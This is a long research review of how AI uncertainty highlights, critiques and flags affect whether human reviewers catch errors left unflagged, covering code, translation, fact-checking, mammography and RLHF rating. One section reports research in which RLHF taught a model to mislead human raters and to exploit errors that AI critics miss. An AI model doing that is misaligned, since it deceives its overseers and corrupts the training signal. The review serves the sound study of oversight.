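Programmers were significantly faster with past-edit highlights than with probability highlights, and they typed significantly less new code than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

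Programmers kept 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens when they saw the past-edit highlights, and 79.3% of all tokens when they saw no highlights. This difference doesn't show that the highlights made them leave unhighlighted code alone, because the second figure includes the tokens most in need of repair.

Other figures in the paper allow a fairer comparison. Without highlights, programmers kept 53.5% of the tokens that the past-edit rule would have marked. The published rates imply that it marked about 23% of all tokens, so the share of the remaining tokens that programmers kept was:

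(79.3 − 0.23 × 53.5) / 0.77 = 87%

Programmers changed unmarked code almost exactly as often with highlights as without them. The highlights did make them change the marked code more often (they kept only 35.3% of it). The three conditions had slightly different mixes of tasks, so the match is partly luck, but there is no sign here that highlights made programmers neglect unmarked code.

In one task, the past-edit highlights marked one error but missed another. Codex's program for converting numbers to base 7 added an extra zero to every answer, and the highlight was on that zero. With the zero deleted, the program passed every automatic test but still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine programmers with past-edit highlights submitted code with this second error, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with no highlights.

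Those three with past-edit highlights submitted their code after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for the two without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of over-reliance but call the evidence inconclusive. The automatic tests also make the result harder to interpret, because all the programmers could run them, and people in any condition might have stopped looking for errors once their code passed every test.

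A real tool wouldn't have records of six people fixing the same code. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) pursues the same goal without such records by developing methods to estimate which lines and tokens will need changes.

### AI comments in code review

In many companies, a second programmer reviews each code change before it goes into use, and now often starts from comments by an AI. Forty-six per cent of developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said they were often worried that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower. Respondents had useful strategies for the other severe problems they reported, but none for this one.

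Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) report the main experiment on this question in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, ranging from misleading documentation to faulty logic, and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developer worked unaided, and in another third, the developer started from a review by ChatGPT and could keep, change or delete its comments.

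ChatGPT's reviews listed an average of 42% of the planted problems, and developers kept 89% of all the issues it raised. But their final reviews contained a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as the unaided reviews. If developers had kept every planted problem ChatGPT found and caught half of the rest, as they did unaided, their reviews would have contained about 71% of the planted problems.

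The shortfall may mean that the developers neglected problems ChatGPT hadn't mentioned. But if all the problems it found were among the half that people notice anyway, its list would have added nothing, and the developers would have found 50% in total without neglecting anything. Both explanations are probably partly right. To settle this, the researchers would need to report how often unaided developers found the problems that ChatGPT missed. The estimate is also imprecise, since the paper's regression is compatible with ChatGPT's review halving or doubling the odds of finding a problem.

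The locations of developers' comments are better evidence that the AI steered them. Individual reviews covered a similar number of lines with and without ChatGPT, but the unaided reviews together covered 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those that started from ChatGPT's comments. Developers with an AI review mostly kept to the places it had pointed out. In teams with several reviewers, people who start from the same AI comments are therefore more likely to miss the same problems.

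Reviews took no less time with ChatGPT's help, and developers were no more confident in them. If over-trust means that people feel reassured and stop early, it doesn't explain this pattern well. Checking the AI's comments also takes time, which may leave less for the rest of the code.

The experiment used ChatGPT running on GPT-4, and newer models would probably find more of the problems. But researchers still use the experiment as evidence about people. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study of AI agents that review code, cites its results when warning against trusting AI reviews too much.

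Eye tracking could show whether reviewers take time away from unmarked code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but labels in two of the files attributed some passages to an AI. Reviewers looked at a passage longer when it had a label, up to 60% longer for complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, didn't change.

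Such a label shows who wrote the code rather than where errors are likely, but it draws the reviewer's attention much as a flag would. The researchers compared each passage with and without its label but didn't do the same for the unlabelled code around it, so reviewers may have taken the extra time from that code or spent longer on the whole review. The researchers planted faults in both labelled and unlabelled passages but didn't score how many the reviewers found.

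## What happens when AI critiques guide the people who rate AI output?

When people who rate AI output miss an error, they can do more lasting damage than a code reviewer who lets one faulty program through, because companies use the ratings to train models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes several answers to a request and people rate or rank them. A second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

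Raters struggle to judge long or technical answers, so developers have tried giving them AI-written critiques that list possible faults. Like a reviewer working with uncertainty flags, a rater with a critique has to decide how hard to look for faults it doesn't list.

### Critiques of summaries and code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test at OpenAI. The researchers asked paid raters to list every fault they could find in short summaries of longer texts. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by a model and could adopt any of them with a click. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they had hidden. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without, and took about as long either way.

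Saunders and colleagues didn't report separately on flaws that the critiques left out, and raters could have reached the 45% in very different ways. Suppose the critiques named 40% of the hidden flaws and raters adopted 70% of those. Out of 100 flaws, raters would have taken 28 from the critiques and found 17 of the other 60 themselves (28%), about the same rate as without help. But if the critiques named 50% and raters adopted 80% of those, they would have taken 40 from the critiques and found only 5 of the other 50 (10%). The team published the critiques that each rater saw and wrote, so someone could work out which example is closer to what happened.

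Raters who saw AI critiques submitted about 50% more faults than raters who didn't. About two thirds of those faults came from the critiques, and the raters wrote only about half as many of their own as unaided raters did. This doesn't necessarily mean they searched less carefully, since they didn't need to write out faults the model had already listed.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried the same idea on code. They trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to point out bugs, and gave its comments to contractors who typically had five years' Python experience. The contractors could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted some of the model's comments but less often added their own.

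With CriticGPT's help, contractors wrote more complete reviews than they did alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. But their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, which suggests they added few of the bugs it had missed. They may have had few to add, because contractors working alone caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT did. The study didn't measure how often contractors, with or without help, found bugs that CriticGPT missed.

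McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". People who saw its critiques agreed that 24% of the answers it objected to deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in favour of critiques, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to. Critiques made no significant difference when contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two programs for hard competition problems.

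### Errors outside the AI's marks

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) measured this more directly. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations and gave each translation a score out of 100. In one version of the task, a tool built on GPT-4 had already marked some errors. The researchers also corrupted some translations and deliberately left the corrupted words unmarked.

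| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Scored the corrupted translation below the original | 86% | 76% |

The first row suggests that AI marks helped raters find errors the AI had missed. But unaided raters often lowered the score without marking the planted error, so they probably noticed more of these errors than the first row shows. Raters with AI marks did worse on scores, which are closer to the ratings used in training. The planted errors were also crude. One translation read "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never", which is much easier to spot than a plausible false claim.

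When the tool marked no errors in a translation, raters usually marked none either. Zouhar and colleagues take this to confirm that the tool finds most errors. It could equally mean that raters trusted translations that the tool had left unmarked.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, found that professional translators kept looking for errors an AI had not marked. For every 100 errors the AI had marked, they added 174 in one language pair and 202 in the other. Including the AI marks they kept or changed, their totals were about 245 and 277, compared with roughly 270 when they worked from scratch. These AI systems missed so many errors that raters would have constantly noticed the omissions, like the students whose gauge alarm often failed to sound.

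The same translators were less reliable at rejecting false marks. They left 13% and 25% of the planted false marks unchanged, and one translator left 79%. Even so, AI marks generally brought their ratings closer to a reference that people had checked twice.

### Evidence helps, verdicts mislead

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which kinds of help have this effect. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

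The table shows how often raters were right on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. The figures marked "about" are conversions from the paper's regression results.

| What raters saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 43% |
| The same, with confidence as well | 84% | about 46% |

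Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made raters much worse when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance, while the harm from a verdict alone wasn't statistically significant. Search results alone and opposing arguments from the AI had no significant effect.

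Raters followed wrong verdicts despite a bonus for accuracy and several warnings that the AI could be mistaken. In a later round, when raters had more practice, quotations no longer helped significantly, and seeing the full output, including confidence, lowered accuracy from 74% to 70%.

A typical critique tells the rater what is wrong, so it resembles the reasoning and verdict more than the quotations. But a critique that misses a fault isn't the same as a wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues counted both false sentences that the AI passed and true ones that it rejected, so their results don't show how often raters overlooked a false sentence because the AI had approved it.

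### Sending only uncertain items to people

Jain and colleagues also tested a scheme in which people never see most of the output. The AI fact-checker's confidence was the share of its repeated runs that agreed with the majority verdict. The system accepted verdicts with confidence above 62%, and people judged the rest.

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Sending the 280 uncertain ones to people raised this to 89.3%, and giving those people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. The researchers used the same sentences to choose the uncertainty threshold, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

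The scheme can't correct errors the AI makes confidently, because no person reviews them. The published accuracy rates imply that about 236 of the AI's verdicts were wrong, and only about 111 of these were on sentences sent to people. The other 125 or so were accepted without review, and they made up about three quarters of the errors left in the best version of the scheme. Even perfect raters could have raised the scheme's accuracy only to 93.5%.

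But having people judge everything would have been worse. Without AI help, their majority verdict was wrong on roughly 292 of the 1,638 sentences that the scheme accepted automatically, more than twice as many as the AI got wrong.

### Experts checking an AI's scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked experts to check an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. The judge scores each video from 1 to 5 on aspects such as accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which gave them 26 usable planted errors.

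Experts caught 44% of these errors, meaning they disagreed with the AI's score. They also disagreed with 10% of its correct scores. They caught bigger errors more often, from 29% of two-point errors to 55% of four-point errors.

Experts in this study caught 51% of the planted scores that were too high ("false positives") and 40% of those that were too low ("false negatives"), so they don't seem to have accepted undeserved praise more readily than undeserved criticism. A score that is too high is the closer match to an unflagged error, because the AI has approved something poor. But there were only nine planted errors of one kind and 17 of the other, and every aspect had a visible score, so experts had no unmarked part to neglect.

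The experts seldom revised their own scores, changing 21% where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Leaving a score alone is often the right response to a planted error, so revising so few in those cases isn't necessarily a failure. Where the researchers hadn't altered the AI's score, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. Nobody rated the videos twice without AI, so some of that improvement could come from taking a second look.

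### Could training favour the errors that flags miss?

If developers train a model on ratings made with critiques, they could encourage the errors that critiques miss, because raters pass answers with those errors more often and training rewards answers that pass. Saunders and colleagues describe a similar risk in an appendix that they label highly speculative. If a model can't explain what is wrong with some of its worse answers, optimising for answers that its critiques don't fault will favour those that only look good.

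The first step only requires raters to catch listed errors more often than unlisted ones, not to become careless. Suppose a critique names 60 of 100 errors, and raters catch 80% of those and 40% of the rest, compared with 50% of each group without the critique. Without it, they miss 50 errors, 20 of which are of kinds the critique doesn't name. With it, they miss 36, of which 24 are of those kinds. Even if raters still caught 50% of the unlisted errors, these would make up most of the errors they missed. Experiments on dictated text and medical images support such a gap in detection rates, but the studies of critiques didn't measure it.

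The second step follows from how RLHF works, but training rewards an overlooked error only when it helps an answer get a higher rating than the alternatives. For example, raters who miss the error might prefer a confident wrong date to an honest "I'm not sure".

The best evidence for the third step comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, people had a few minutes to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming. This shows that a model can learn in training to exploit what raters miss, but the experiment didn't test whether it also learns to exploit what an AI critic misses.

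None of these studies tested the whole process, from critiques to ratings to the trained model. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare models trained with and without critique-assisted ratings, but they found it too expensive. They instead assume that catching more bugs leads to a better model, and warn that critics could introduce consistent biases into the ratings. Occasional careless mistakes by different raters tend to average out over a large dataset, but if every rater gets critiques from the same model, they may all miss the same errors.

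The main reply is that raters still catch more errors in total when they have critiques. Raters with critiques found many more of the hidden flaws in summaries, so training on their ratings should penalise more errors. Unaided raters also share blind spots. In one video that Dong and colleagues used, the narrator placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI noticed the mistake.

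This reply is strongest at the start of training. As the model learns to avoid the errors the critic catches, the critic's recall on the remaining errors will fall. With the catch rates above, the critique stops helping once recall drops below 25%. Developers can retrain the critic, and McAleese and colleagues updated theirs twice while contractors were writing bugs meant to fool it. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise those answers improved faster. On summaries, though, models were better at recognising poor answers than at explaining what was wrong with them, and this gap did not appear to narrow as models grew.

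## Which designs keep reviewers checking the unflagged part?

Designers who want to keep flags but also get reviewers to check the unflagged text can change what the flags cover, what reviewers know about them, or when reviewers see them. Few researchers have tested whether such changes help reviewers catch errors that the flags miss. Most have asked people how much they trust a display or how easy it is to use, and a design can score well on both while reviewers miss just as many errors in the unflagged text.

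### Marking what has passed a check

In the news experiments, adding "TRUE" labels stopped people from treating a missing label as approval. An AI tool could do the same by marking every claim that passed a check in green and every doubtful claim in orange, and leaving the rest unmarked, so that a missing mark means "not checked".

Green marks work only if they reflect a check against outside evidence, like the one a fact-checker makes before labeling a headline "TRUE". A green mark based on model confidence means only that the model was sure or kept giving the same answer, which can also happen when it is wrong. In the *SPANUQ* data, marking every span with an agreement score below 0.2 green would put green marks on 91 errors that are now unmarked.

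Suppose someone looks up 400 of the 850 unflagged claims in the running example, corrects the 19 or so errors she finds, and marks all 400 green. The other 450 still contain about 21 errors, but the next reader can see from the missing mark that nobody has checked them. If the tool instead turns all 850 claims green because their uncertainty is low, the green text contains all 40 errors. Marking only the checked claims requires 400 look-ups, which is work the flags were supposed to save.

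Software can do some of that work. In October 2024, Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* described a button that ran a web search on a chatbot's answer and coloured its statements green or orange. The colours had the same meanings that Li and Aral gave their participants. Searching the web is closer to how a fact-checker works than estimating a probability is, but web pages can contain the same mistake as the chatbot's answer. If enough pages said that Curie's 1911 prize was in physics, the button could colour that false claim green.

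Readers also have to know what the colours mean. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Augenstein (2026) combined eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151 on questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. People interpreted AI confidence in varied and ambiguous ways. Confidence marks and sources changed their first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. Reviewers seldom learn whether an unflagged claim is correct, so their first impressions are likely to last. The study measured trust and perceived accuracy, but it didn't test whether people caught errors that the marks had missed.

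### Colouring every phrase

Another design colours every phrase on a scale from red to green, so no text is left plain. With a single threshold, a phrase that was almost flagged looks the same as one that scored far below the threshold, whereas a colour scale shows the difference. At a threshold of 0.5, the *SPANUQ* scores left 147 errors unmarked. On a colour scale, 56 of them would get an intermediate colour, but the other 91 would be at the green end.

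*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with others in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an answer containing errors, and a source text they were to treat as accurate. They rated the plain answer first, then six marked-up versions. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale for the three most relevant displays.

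| Display | Trust in the AI (first, second experiment) | Ease of checking the answer (first, second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63, 2.75 | 4.29, 4.81 |
| Only low-scoring phrases coloured | 3.22, 3.38 | 4.53, 4.58 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31, 3.67 | 4.74, 5.03 |

Participants in both experiments liked the version with all phrases coloured best. They didn't rate it significantly higher for trust or ease than the version with only low-scoring phrases coloured, and they rated it significantly easier than plain text only in the first experiment.

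Trust rose even though the wording never changed and about half of the answer in the first experiment was wrong. That may be reasonable, because the question was about the AI system, and a system that flags its mistakes deserves more trust than one that doesn't. Do and colleagues also found that people who had first rated the answer inaccurate came to trust the AI more, while those who had rated it accurate came to trust it less. They take it as a sign that the colours helped people calibrate their trust. But regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern, and only 17 people in one experiment and 13 in the other had rated the answer accurate.

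The bigger problem is that the scores drew on knowledge of the right answer, which a real tool doesn't have. The researchers wrote the scores by hand in the first experiment and computed them in the second by comparing the faulty answer with a correct version. Participants also didn't have to find errors, so Do and colleagues can't show whether full colouring helps people catch an error marked with high confidence or makes them more likely to accept it. If full colouring raises trust in a tool whose green text contains such errors, the higher rating is a drawback.

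Full colouring also clutters the page. In the second experiment, colouring every term separately made checking feel harder than with plain text (4.23 versus 4.81). Do and colleagues suggest letting users filter out the accurate terms, which would bring back unmarked text.

### Telling reviewers what the flags miss

A warning that the flags miss some errors is easy to add, and it should help if reviewers neglect unflagged text because they overestimate the flags. The psychologists Melina Kunar and Derrick Watson tested this kind of warning with mammograms in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. Each of their three experiments had 40 participants without medical training. As in their earlier experiments, a red box surrounded 60% of the masses and was misplaced or missing for the rest.

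In the first experiment, half of the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that using the boxes incorrectly was likely to make them miss a cancer. The warning made no significant difference to misses or false alarms.

The second experiment used a much blunter message. The warned group read that people rely on the boxes and don't search properly, that the boxes are often wrong, and that they should ignore them. The comparison group read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.04). They did no better when there was no box (p = 0.45). They still benefited from correct boxes, which suggests that they couldn't fully ignore them.

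Half of the images in that experiment contained a cancer. In the third experiment, only one in ten did, and the same warning reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses of any kind. Reviewing text is usually more like the third experiment, because most claims are correct. An image with a misplaced box is like a page with flags on the wrong sentences, and an image with no box is like a page with no flags. So there is some evidence that a strong warning helps on flagged pages when errors are common, but none that it helps on pages with no flags.

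These results are a poor guide to what an accurate warning would do. Kunar and Watson had no group that read a neutral message, so part of the difference could come from the other group's instruction to use the boxes. Telling people to ignore the marks also makes little sense in a real tool, because it would be simpler to switch the tool off. A reviewer needs a figure for what the flags miss, preferably by kind of error, such as "this tool finds 90% of wrong dates but only 15% of wrong relations". These participants got no such figure. The students with the miss-prone gauge alarm did get an accurate description, but they also got feedback after every trial.

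Nover and colleagues report a narrower rule for radiologists, who must not disregard a finding just because the software hasn't marked it. Applied to text, such a rule is meant to stop a reviewer from noticing something odd in an unflagged passage and letting it pass, but it can't help with errors she never notices.

### Reading first and seeing the flags afterwards

If flags appear only after a reviewer has read the whole text, the reviewer can't use them to skip the unflagged parts. US regulators required this order for early mammography software. Innolitics' page *SECOND LOOK* describes one such approval, from January 2002, under which the product was to show its marks "after the initial reading has been completed".

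The rule no longer covers every product. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved this kind of software out of the agency's strictest class of devices. Innolitics lists MammoScreen 2.0, which the agency cleared in November 2021 for use while the radiologist reads the images.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), twenty people without medical training each judged 1,000 mammograms with the computer's boxes visible from the start and 1,000 with the boxes appearing only after they had given a first answer, which they could then change. One image in ten contained a cancer.

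Participants missed 21% of cancers when the boxes came second and 29% when they were there from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. These figures may give equal weight to cancers with a correct box, a misplaced box and no box, as the paper's statistical analysis does. If so, the shares of all cancers missed would be about 17% and 20%, because most cancers had a correct box.

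The gain came from images with a misplaced box; for cancers without a box, the order made no significant difference. Even the gain with misplaced boxes may not mean that people found the cancer, because they answered only "present" or "absent" and didn't point to a location. Their second look lasted about half a second, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first, so they hardly searched again. Kunar thinks they probably assumed that the box marked something they had missed. If so, they gave the right answer because they trusted a box on healthy tissue. A reviewer who trusted a misplaced flag in text might, for example, reject a correct date and leave the real error in place.

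Reading first also made the correct boxes less useful. Participants missed 11% of correctly boxed cancers when the boxes came second and 6% when the boxes came first. Kunar suggests that people stick to an answer once they have given it.

Readers may also relax during the first pass because they know the software will follow. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of an image when they expected marks later than when they had no software. She argues that her own results suggest otherwise. But she compared two ways of using the software, while Du-Crow's team compared using it with not having it, so both findings could be right.

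Making the second step optional didn't work well. In another experiment by Kunar, participants could ask for the boxes after their first answer, but did so on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes were always visible, though they raised far fewer false alarms (17%, compared with 30%). The colours in Google's double-check also appeared only when someone clicked a button.

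For text, the main drawback is that reviewers must read everything before the flags can save any time. The tool would also have to keep their first findings. In the Italian mammography study, radiologists who read again with software became less likely to suspect the cancers it hadn't marked, so a first reading offers little protection if reviewers can drop its findings unnoticed during the second.

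### Fewer flags, or flags with reasons

Showing fewer flags removes false alarms and gives reviewers more time for the unflagged text, but it also leaves more errors in that text. In the *SPANUQ* data, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 more than doubles the number of unflagged errors. Reviewers would have to become much better at checking unflagged text just to leave the same number of errors overall. When German speakers corrected transcripts, their overall error rate was almost the same with sparse flags as with dense ones.

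A tool can give reasons for its flags to get reviewers to think about them. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes a browser extension that highlights faulty arguments in online comments. Hovering over a highlight shows an explanation, and the tool suggests searches and questions that might challenge the comment. Users can also mark passages themselves and say what is wrong with them, which gives them a way to respond to text the software didn't flag.

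Eighteen people tried the tool on an online forum. They became more attentive to the comments and more cynical about them, and many liked the suggested searches. They also noticed that the tool missed things and made mistakes. Concerns included information overload, over-reliance and the implied truth effect, so giving reasons for the flagged passages didn't settle how to treat the unflagged ones. The study looked at how people used and experienced the tool, and it doesn't report how often they caught fallacies that the highlights missed.

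Lim and colleagues told users that the software was about 84% accurate at detecting fallacies. Disclosing accuracy is sensible, but reviewers can't work out from a single accuracy figure how many errors the flags miss. In the running example, 90% of the claims are correct, so a tool that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate while missing every error.

An AI's reasons can also persuade people of something false. In the Google DeepMind experiment on fact-checking, the AI's reasoning and verdict misled raters, but quotations from sources didn't, so a flag that links to evidence is probably safer than one that gives the AI's reasoning.

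*U-Lens* instead makes reviewers choose which statements to check. In its main study, 18 regular users of AI chatbots, aged 18 to 26, had a limited number of checks for the statements in a long answer, and then had to prepare a more reliable version for someone else. Each person used both *U-Lens* and a simpler display with confidence cues.

A budget like this makes it possible to see whether reviewers neglect low-uncertainty claims, because a log would show how many checks those claims received. But a sample of 18 could reliably detect only a large change in how many confident errors people catch.

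### Ordinary review of some unflagged items

As a last remedy, an organisation can require reviewers to check some unflagged items as they would without the tool. This doesn't rely on reviewers overcoming their own habits.

Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits if over- and underpayments reach 6% of the total. In the simulation, an AI reads each case file before payment and flags possible mistakes. It catches 80% of the mistakes that leave a trace in the file, and 80% of its flags are right. It can't catch income from a job the applicant never mentioned, much as a text checker can't highlight a missing sentence.

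The simulation started with 27 states and districts at or above the 6% limit. Checking only the flags brought 19 of them below the limit. When reviewers checked the flags first and then did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, starting with the riskiest, 26 fell below it.

| Assumption about the AI | Below 6% with flags only | Below 6% with flags and ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of detectable errors | 19 | 26 |
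| Flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| Flags 100% of detectable errors | 21 | 27 |
| Can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |

The last row, which is the most relevant to confident errors, covers the case where the AI fails to detect more kinds of mistake than its makers expected. In that case, five states lose out under the flags-only system, compared with one when ordinary review backs up the flags.

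In the main version, once a case had a flag, reviewers checked only that flag and never searched the rest of the file. This was one reason the District of Columbia stayed above the limit. When Chohlas-Wood also let reviewers search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 got below 6%, though most needed to spend more. The unhighlighted parts of a memo with three highlights need checking too, since a rule that sends only documents with no flags for full review would miss every unflagged error in a flagged document.

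Ordinary review takes a lot of time for each error it finds. In the simulation, a flag takes five minutes to check and has a 64% chance of leading to a correction, or about eight minutes per correction. An ordinary check of one part of a file takes ten minutes and fixes any errors there half the time. If one part in ten contained an error, reviewers would spend 200 minutes on ordinary checks for each successful one. Even so, combining flags with ordinary review took far less time than doing without the AI. Selecting cases by a statistical risk score alone typically took about seven times as long.

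These results come from a simulation that uses assumed rates and no real reviewers. The simulated reviewers succeed on half of their ordinary checks, no matter how many flags they have just seen. Real reviewers might hurry through files the AI had passed, as the readers of unmarked mammograms may have done. The simulation shows what the remedy can achieve if people do the extra checks properly, but not whether they will.

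A small random sample won't catch many errors by itself. In the running example, checking 85 of the 850 unflagged claims at random would find about four of the 40 errors. The reviewer would find more by checking claims about relations, where the tool is weakest, but a random sample gives a fair estimate of how many errors the flags miss.

### What products and guidance advise

Google's 2024 help page is unusual in explaining what a missing highlight means: either there wasn't enough information to evaluate the statement, or the statement wasn't intended to be factual. Neither means that the statement is correct. Treating both cases alike is unhelpful because an unverifiable drug dose looks the same as a polite greeting. The page also says the feature skips some content, such as code and certain tables. By October 2026, Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* covered only sources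 and related links and no longer described the colours.

Microsoft's guidance for designers is more favourable to uncertainty flags and covers unflagged text less. A Microsoft review of research (2024) describes highlights as a promising way to convey uncertainty. Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting* states that marking low-probability words can reduce over-reliance, and cites the car experiment, in which the highlights fell on the errors. Neither discusses what readers may conclude about unmarked words. Microsoft's *Google Gemini* lists "none" as one of the three highlight colours, without explaining how readers should interpret it.

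In other guidance, Microsoft recommends highlights to show users when to verify. Users who took this literally would skip everything else, including high-confidence errors. In the same guidance, Microsoft also suggests confirmation dialogues and giving people time to think, which could apply to the whole output, and asks designers whether users understand that they need to review AI responses.

Microsoft repeatedly warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* that teams must therefore test these measures with users. This is good advice, but a team that measured only trust, or only how often reviewers caught flagged errors, could follow it and still not notice the errors reviewers missed in unflagged text.

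| Remedy | Evidence on unflagged errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mark checked items too | None for AI text. "TRUE" labels removed the extra willingness to share unlabelled false headlines | Someone has to do the checks, and green marks based on confidence endorse confident errors |
| Colour every phrase | None. Do and colleagues measured trust, ease and preference | Clutter, and confident errors turn green |
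| State what the flags miss | A strong warning reduced misses when a mark was elsewhere and cancers were common. It didn't help when there was no mark or when cancers were rarer | Very little, unless reviewers start ignoring useful flags |
| Read first, see flags afterwards | No significant change for cancers without a mark. The gain when a mark was elsewhere may come from trusting the wrong mark | A full first reading, and more misses among correctly marked cancers (11%, compared with 6%) |
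| Show fewer flags, or add reasons | No direct test. Fewer flags leave more errors unmarked | Lower recall, or more to read for each flag |
| Review some unflagged items | Simulation only: 26 of 27 states and districts got below the limit, compared with 19 using flags alone | Slow checks that mostly find nothing |

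## How can a team test whether its own flags cause over-trust?

A team can test its flags by giving reviewers documents with known errors, then counting how many unflagged errors they catch with and without flags. Suppose the document is a memo of 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and the tool, as in the running example, flags six of the errors and nine correct claims, leaving four errors unflagged. The team randomly assigns reviewers to three groups and gives them all the same text. One group sees no flags, another sees the flags, and the third sees the flags plus a remedy the team is considering, such as a note on the kinds of error the tool tends to miss.

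The main result is how often each group catches the same four unflagged errors. If reviewers catch 50% of them without flags and 40% with flags, the flags have lowered the detection rate by ten percentage points. The last group's rate shows how much of that drop the remedy reverses. The team should also report the total number of errors caught, which shows whether the flags help overall.

Before the test, the team has to decide what counts as catching an error. Both correcting an error and marking it as doubtful should count. The number of edits is a poor measure, since many edits are matters of taste. It is safer to have someone check each reviewer's work against the list of known errors and record which ones the reviewer caught. That person shouldn't know which group the reviewer was in.

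### Choosing the errors

The tool's own mistakes are the most realistic test material, but an expert has to check every claim to find them, and a document may contain too few. Many researchers therefore plant errors. Sarti and colleagues altered translations by hand, for example by replacing the enzyme alkaline phosphatase with a protein kinase. They did this before generating the highlights, so the tools could mark the planted errors like any others.

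Asking a model to write the planted errors for a test may not work. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a test of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant. When they told the assistant to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused in all five runs and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planted error. They now insert the errors with code after the model replies.

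The unflagged errors may be inherently harder to spot than the flagged ones, so a team that also wants to compare the two should rotate the flags to cancel out differences in difficulty. It can make five versions of the memo, each leaving a different four of the ten errors unflagged, so that every error is unflagged in two versions and flagged in three.

Rotation also makes the test less realistic, because a real detector doesn't miss errors at random. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems make mistakes unlike human ones, and that training on human feedback favours output that looks correct to human judges. So reviewers may find a colleague's planted errors easier to spot than the tool's own. The team should repeat the test with real errors that its detector missed, again comparing reviewers who see flags with reviewers who don't.

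Test documents also tend to contain far more errors than ordinary ones, which can make reviewers unusually thorough. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search displays of letters for rare targets. Adding displays that always contained a target, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays. In one experiment, the share found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. The researchers conclude that the added displays worked mainly by making targets seem more common.

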